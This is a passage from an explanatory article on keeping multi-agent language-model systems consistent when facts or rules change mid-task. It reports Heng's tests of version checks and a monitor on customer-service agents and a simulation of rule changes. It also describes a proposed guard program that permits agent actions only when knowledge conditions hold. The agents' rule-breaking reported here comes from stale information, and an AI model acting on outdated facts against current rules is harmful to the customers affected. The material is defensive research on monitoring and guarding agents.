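3. Just before the action takes effect, the software checks that all those versions are still current. It makes the check and the change in one indivisible step, so nothing can change in between.

If every action follows this procedure, the result is the same as if the agents had acted one at a time. Step 2 is the hardest for a language model, because it may have relied on anything in its context, including a price it read several turns earlier.

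Heng tested this on customer-service tasks for a phone company, adding changes to the facts while the agent worked. The most protected version combined version checks with a monitor that warned the agent if a completed change came undone. The following figures are the cases in which the agent broke the rule being tested or left the undone change unrepaired:

| Change during the work | No checks | Checks of current rules | Version checks and monitor |
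|---|---|---|---|
| An allowed action becomes forbidden, and similar changes | 14 of 34 | 0 of 35 | 0 of 34 |
| A fact changes after the agent reads it | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Something undoes a completed change | 15 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

An ordinary check is enough when it already covers the fact that changed. Heng introduced the changes deliberately, so the figures do not show how often such failures occur in practice.

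A change to the rule itself is harder to handle because it can make a new fact relevant. If a company starts requiring special approval for hazardous goods, checking the budget's version will not reveal that the approval is missing. Heng simulated, without language models, 200 projects in which the purchasing rules changed two or three times. Software that kept the old rules accepted 3,961 invalid actions. Software that applied the new rules but still recorded only the facts the old rules required had to block 2,618 valid ones. Reassessing which facts mattered after each rule change avoided both kinds of error.

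Version checks also work better for orders and files than for physical conditions like the river at the bridge. The river has no version number, so someone must measure it and update the record. The software can refuse an order at the last moment, but it can't undo a robot's entry onto the bridge.

A guard can also make permission depend on what an agent knows. *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (Nasiri, Arvenaghi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design in which a language model suggests an action and a separate program, the guard, permits it only if the action's knowledge condition holds. The guard checks an exact record of who knows what, and must check again if the record changes before the action takes effect. In the paper's example, three agents each start with one secret, and two agents on a call share all the secrets they have. Agent a may call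 b only if a does not yet know b's secret, so the guard permits the first call and refuses a second.

At the bridge, such a guard could let W enter only if W knows that E has left. It would have to record everything W learns from its sensors and from messages, or it would wrongly keep W waiting. It would also have to account for the limits of those sensors, because W does not know that E has left if a sensor falsely reports it.

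Nasiri and colleagues have not reported testing the design with real agents. They prove that the guard makes the same decisions whatever positive probabilities are given to the possible histories, because the guard counts a fact as known only if its probability is one. They also prove that a program can always decide a limited class of conditions, such as "a knows that b has c's secret". That proof does not cover nested knowledge such as "a knows that b knows that c has d's secret", the kind that three robots must have to cross in a fixed order.
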